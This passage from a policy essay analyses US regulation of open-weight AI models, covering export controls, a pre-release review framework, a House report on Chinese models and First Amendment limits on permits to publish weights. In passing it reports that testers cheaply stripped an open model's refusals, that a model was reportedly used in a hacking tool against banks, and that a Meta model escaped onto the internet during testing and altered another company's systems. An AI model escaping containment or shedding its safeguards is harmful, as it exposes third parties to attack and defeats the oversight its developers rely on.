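The third reply is that governments could agree on limits. If China also forbade publication, the foreign equivalent might not appear for years. This is conceivable because Beijing hasn't decided how open it wants its models to be. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and "security and controllability". A week later, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

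MacCarthy thinks the United States and China can cooperate where their shared interest is narrow and technical, and points out that they already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. He wants the United States to require every AI model, foreign or domestic, to meet its safety rules before entering the American market, partly to give China a reason to negotiate.

Scam centres are easier to agree on than model weights, because neither government gains much from them. The House committees describe open models as part of a Chinese strategy for winning influence and customers. An agreement covering only models that can help make a pandemic virus would barely interfere with that strategy, so it has a better chance than one covering every model near the frontier. Trump spoke warmly when he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no agreement on weights has been reported.

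### Washington restricts the hosted models

American policy in 2026 has been strictest with hosted models and reportedly exempts open ones, which is nearly the reverse of what the licensing drafts intended.

On 2 June the president signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the Center for American Progress, the order says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. An article in Lawfare reports that the department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, and that the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model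 before.

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The article presents the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere.

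That reading is doubtful for hacking. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after the directive, but the model did far worse than the older Mythos Preview on CAISI's test of attacks on Chrome. The controls may have ended instead because Anthropic gave the government what it wanted. A single letter had ended access to Fable 5 worldwide, but a letter could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 after its release.

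OpenAI was more careful with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch, and it got approval for a general release in July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto licensing system".

The White House then finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering models made by American companies. MacCarthy believes it also covers Chinese models.

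Outsiders can't settle the question, because the government hasn't published the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. Bot Mutiny reports that when an advocacy group sued for the records, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Even the developers who stand to benefit from the exemption may not have read the framework, because the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

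The framework reportedly applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so it would leave out most open models even without an exemption. This weakens one defence of the exemption, that open models are less capable. The exemption would matter only when an open model reached the frontier, which is when a review would be most useful. It would also reward the riskier choice. If Alder hosted such a model, the government would expect to examine it first, but Alder could skip the review by publishing the weights.

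### Reviewing open models or rewarding their release

MacCarthy argues for including open models by comparing two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. In August, Meta disclosed that version 1.1, a hosted model, had got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake, and had altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing version 1.2 less rigorously than version 1.1 just because Meta intended to publish its weights.

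Critics answer that reviewing an open model is pointless, since users can strip out the safeguards the reviewers approved. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, which is true but doesn't show that reviewing removable safeguards is useful. A better answer, as with the audits in the Center's 2025 bill, is to test the model without its safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, which a government reviewer could easily afford.

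MacCarthy accepts that a review has no force unless the government can ban a model that fails it. Alder would then, in effect, need a licence to publish. If a Chinese developer's model failed, the ban would apply to American websites, cloud companies and businesses that host or use it, with all the gaps described above. This is still a reasonable trade-off for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but the government should expect the rule to be much less effective against foreign models.

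A different approach rewards companies for publishing models that pass a risk evaluation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and other security threats. In return, the Institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent evaluation.

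The proposal's main attraction is that it would give American businesses a reliable alternative to Chinese models, which they now choose largely on price. They can't plan around American open releases because those are voluntary and irregular. The proposal also fits the marginal-risk argument fairly well. If a company published a model six months behind its best one, equally capable Chinese weights would often be public already, so the release would add little danger.

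The antitrust safe harbour has a large gap as a safety measure, because a company that doesn't want the protection could publish whatever it liked. A smaller developer such as Alder might have no use for it. The schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass a model that was due for release. The safe harbour would work better alongside a power to refuse dangerous releases than as a substitute for one. Safer American models would also do little to stop criminals, who could keep using whichever model had the weakest safeguards.

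### The House report on Chinese models

The House committees' report came out on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation by their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. It used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies and found that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny.

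The chairs warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite GLM-5.3, which took five months to match Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. That lag is well within AISI's range, so the finding mostly supports the existing estimate.

Much of the report addresses a different danger from the one in the licensing drafts. The chairs worry mainly that a Chinese model might harm an American business that relies on it, for example by writing insecure code or leaving the business dependent on a Chinese supplier, while the Center for AI Policy worried that a model's user might harm other people. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, recording which models a product contains, and building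 American open models. These measures would protect a power company from using a model with hidden flaws, but would do almost nothing to stop a criminal from downloading the same model to attack the company.

The report gives an example of the second danger. Several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions were breached in late September and early October, and according to public reports the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American permit requirement for publishing weights would not have applied to the model's developer, and a ban on American contractors using the model would not have helped the banks.

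The US government has so far not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that officials had discussed adding more Chinese AI companies to the Entity List over claims that they copied American models, but had not done so by mid-October. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that in November the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because disclosure would avoid new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure would also let officials identify the businesses using a model that later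 proved dangerous.

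## Whether the US Constitution allows a permit to publish weights

A law requiring a permit to publish weights would mostly bind American developers, who could challenge it in court. Alder's lawyers would argue that it violates the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. The argument depends largely on whether publishing weights counts as speech, and no American court appears to have ruled on that.

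### Permission beforehand and liability afterwards

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means preventing people from speaking instead of holding them responsible afterwards. A newspaper that prints a libel may have to pay damages, but a judge will almost never forbid it to print. The threat of damages can also discourage speech, but the speaker decides whether to take the risk, and a court later considers what was said and what harm it did. Under a permit rule, nobody may speak until an official agrees, so a slow or biased official can silence someone without proving anything. If publishing weights is speech, the Center for AI Policy's permits are harder to defend than SB 1047's duty of care, which didn't require anyone's approval.

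Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish classic prior restraints, which forbid publication outright, from administrative ones, such as licensing schemes. They think a permit requirement for releasing weights would be administrative, and that courts would probably accept it with enough safeguards. To impose a classic restraint, the government must prove that publication will cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That phrase comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Published newspapers can't be recalled any more than published weights can, so the permanence of publication isn't enough to justify a ban.

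The government won a classic prior restraint in 1979, when a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, in effect accepting the marginal-risk argument that a publication adds little danger when similar information is already public.

### The cases that treated code as speech

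In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the program or his paper about it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code, the text programmers write and read, much as mathematicians do in equations. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, though other courts often cite it.

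In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

Of the three cases, Alder would cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) first. A website had posted a program for unlocking DVDs as both source code and object code, the version a computer runs. The Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covered both when one programmer was communicating with another. This helps Alder because weights resemble object code much more than source code.

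But the website lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. The ban passed because it targeted what the program did to DVDs. Alder could likewise persuade a judge that its weights are speech and still lose the case.

Other arguments for protection start from what a model produces. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as protected editorial judgement. Paradis (2024) also starts from *Moody* and thinks laws on language models raise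 "significant, even urgent" First Amendment questions. The Abundance Institute told the NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models.

The editorial argument would be very strong against an agency that refused permits to models because of their political slant. It's weaker against one that refuses a permit because a model can guide an amateur through growing a virus, since Alder presumably didn't choose that ability in order to convey a message.

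### Why weights may be different

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other but use weights to make a machine act. A programmer can read a short Python program and see what it does, but even an expert has to run a model or analyse it with other software to learn what its billions of numerical weights do.

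He also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works. Anything communicates information about itself, so if that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover bank robbery because it shows people how to rob a bank.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If a developer published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win. A ban on weights might also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code isn't speech. He thinks this second exception seldom matters because most people use hosted models, but that reasoning is weaker for a hospital that can't send its records to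 another company's servers.

Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion by dividing a model into parts. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably not the weights, which nobody discusses number by number. If they are right, Congress could stop Alder from publishing its weights but would have much more trouble stopping it from publishing a paper on how it trained them.

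They also compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. But the court expressed no opinion on object code, because nobody had given it evidence about how people use object code to communicate. *Corley* supports protecting object code, at least when it passes between programmers.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its answers aren't speech and users have no speech right to receive them. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does protect text that a person uses a model to write. A court could accept their view and still treat the weights as equipment rather than speech.

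### The ruling on printable guns

The closest case so far is about guns. New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state except a licensed gun maker a digital file that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued. The law resembles a weights permit because both limit who may receive a file that becomes dangerous when a machine uses it.

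In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code but doesn't cover "purely functional code" with no expressive use. Whoever claims protection must show that a particular use of the code expresses something. Courts should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything.

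The company had mostly asserted that its files were expressive, without explaining how, and it had declined the district court's offer to let it add details. So the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether files for printing guns are speech.

Alder would do poorly on this test if it published weights for businesses to run. A university group would do better if it published a small model so that other researchers could study how particular weights produce particular behaviour. Those researchers would be using the weights to discuss an idea, as cryptographers did with Snuffle. This argument will get stronger as people get better at interpreting weights.

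The ruling binds federal courts only in the Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court had not announced by 2 December whether it would take the case. If it does, it could settle how far the First Amendment covers code, although the petition also raises the separate question of whether the case belonged in Texas.

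This year's only comparable dispute over AI was about access to hosted models. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that a company called Legion had sued over the Commerce Department directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models. A ruling for Legion wouldn't necessarily help Alder, because Legion is a customer trying to regain a service and isn't asking to publish anything.

### The 2024 draft if weights are speech

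Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center's 2024 bill "an outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz dismissed this as crying wolf. He complained that no critic said how likely a court was to strike down each bill.

Duffield is probably wrong if weights aren't speech. Judges could still overturn arbitrary decisions by the agency, and they expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide a question of great economic or political importance. The draft addresses this "major questions" doctrine with a clause stating that Congress intends to give the agency this power.

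If weights are speech, however, Duffield has a good case. Mark and Scher list four safeguards for licensing speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. The draft does badly on at least two.

The permit system's standards are its biggest constitutional problem. The agency would score applications, but the statute would set no passing mark and would let the agency change the scoring scheme and consider an applicant's reputation. The Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down permit laws for marches and newspaper racks that gave officials too much discretion, even without proof that anyone had abused it. Here, an agency that disliked a company's chief executive could lower the company's score without ever having to admit why. The drafters had some legitimate reasons for including reputation, such as wanting to know whether a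 company can protect its weights from theft, but the agency could test that directly.

The 60-day review is easier to defend because it has a fixed deadline. Still, in 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film-licensing system whose administrative stage took 50 to 57 days. Testing a frontier model takes longer than watching a film, so a judge might allow 60 days. But under the draft, panels may run late, and a refused applicant must go through the appeals board before reaching a court.

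The draft also puts the burden of proof on those it restricts, while in a free-speech case the government would normally have to justify the rule. Alder has to show that it qualifies for a permit, and a court may overturn a stricter scoring rule only on clear and convincing evidence.

The draft also requires a permit to possess Tier 3 weights. If weights are speech, this is like requiring a licence to own a book, and it would be harder to defend than a limit on the original publisher.

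A court would examine the refusal itself more strictly if the rule targeted a model's content. Many safety tests assess the text a model writes, such as instructions for a weapon, so Mark and Scher advise regulators to prepare for strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

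*Holder* would help the government justify refusing a permit for Alder's virus model. It would help much less with a model in Tier 3 only because it's near the frontier, since officials couldn't name a specific danger. The government would also struggle to explain what a refusal achieved if equally capable weights were already online.

Mowshowitz wanted the draft to admit that it forbids open release in Tier 3, but an explicit ban would look more like a classic restraint. So would the Sanders–Casar pause and the draft's emergency powers, which would let the president seize weights or order a general moratorium for up to a year. Hiding a ban in the scoring scheme wouldn't solve the problem either. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defends SB 1047, concedes that a regulator who deliberately set standards nobody could meet might fail even the more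 lenient test.

### Asking judges to repair the law

Most long statutes have a severability clause, which directs courts to keep the rest of the law if they strike down one part. The draft's clause states that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It keeps the rest of the law in force unless doing so would be counterproductive for safety. If striking a part would leave the law ineffective, the clause directs courts to "amend that portion of the Act" to reduce major security risks as far as the Constitution permits.

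Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, read this as almost literally claiming that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". That's unfair, because the clause expressly accepts the Constitution's limits. Mowshowitz disliked the wording at first but later changed his mind. He pointed out that the second part is weaker than an ordinary severability clause, since it lets a court strike down more of the law when the remainder would do harm. He also thought judges should try to carry out what Congress intended. For example, if the Supreme Court had refused in 2012 to treat the penalty for lacking health insurance as a tax, he would have wanted Congress to have let the Court turn it into one. He added that he might be misunderstanding the law.

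Judges can choose a narrow reading of an ambiguous law, but turning a penalty into a tax, for example, means writing a new law, which is Congress's job. A court could easily strike out the reputation factor, but if it found the 60-day limit too long, it would have to choose a new one, such as 45 or 20 days.

The Supreme Court did something similar in 1971, when it saved a customs law on obscene imports by reading in deadlines of 14 days to start a court case and 60 days to decide it. But it had evidence that Congress wanted quick decisions, and it was filling a gap in the law. A request to rewrite whatever turns out to be invalid gives judges much less guidance, and Alder wouldn't know which rules applied to its release until they finished. Congress could avoid most of these problems by writing the fallback itself, for instance a 30-day limit that applies if a court rejects the 60-day one.

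### Drafting a permit that could survive

Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection, even though they doubt that weights qualify. This is sensible, because a law drafted on that assumption would also survive if courts gave weights less protection.

Such a law would name the abilities that justify refusal, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and the tests used to detect them. It would replace reputation with specific security requirements and drop the permit for downloaders. It would not restrict papers or source code, so developers could still publish their ideas. A marginal-risk test would also help, because the government could then show that each refusal prevented some harm.

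Free-speech law favours quick permit decisions, but automatically approving a permit when the agency misses its deadline could allow a dangerous model to be released permanently. Congress could instead give the agency 30 days to decide and 14 more to defend any refusal in court, then give the judge 30 days to rule. Alder would keep the weights private in the meantime and have a ruling within 74 days.

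The illustrative redraft of the open-source clause required Alder to prove that its model adds almost no danger, which would be constitutionally risky if weights are speech. A safer version would require Alder to hand over its test results and give the agency access to the model, but the government would have to prove the danger in court. This concession would weaken the law more than any other, because Alder could publish if the trial was inconclusive.
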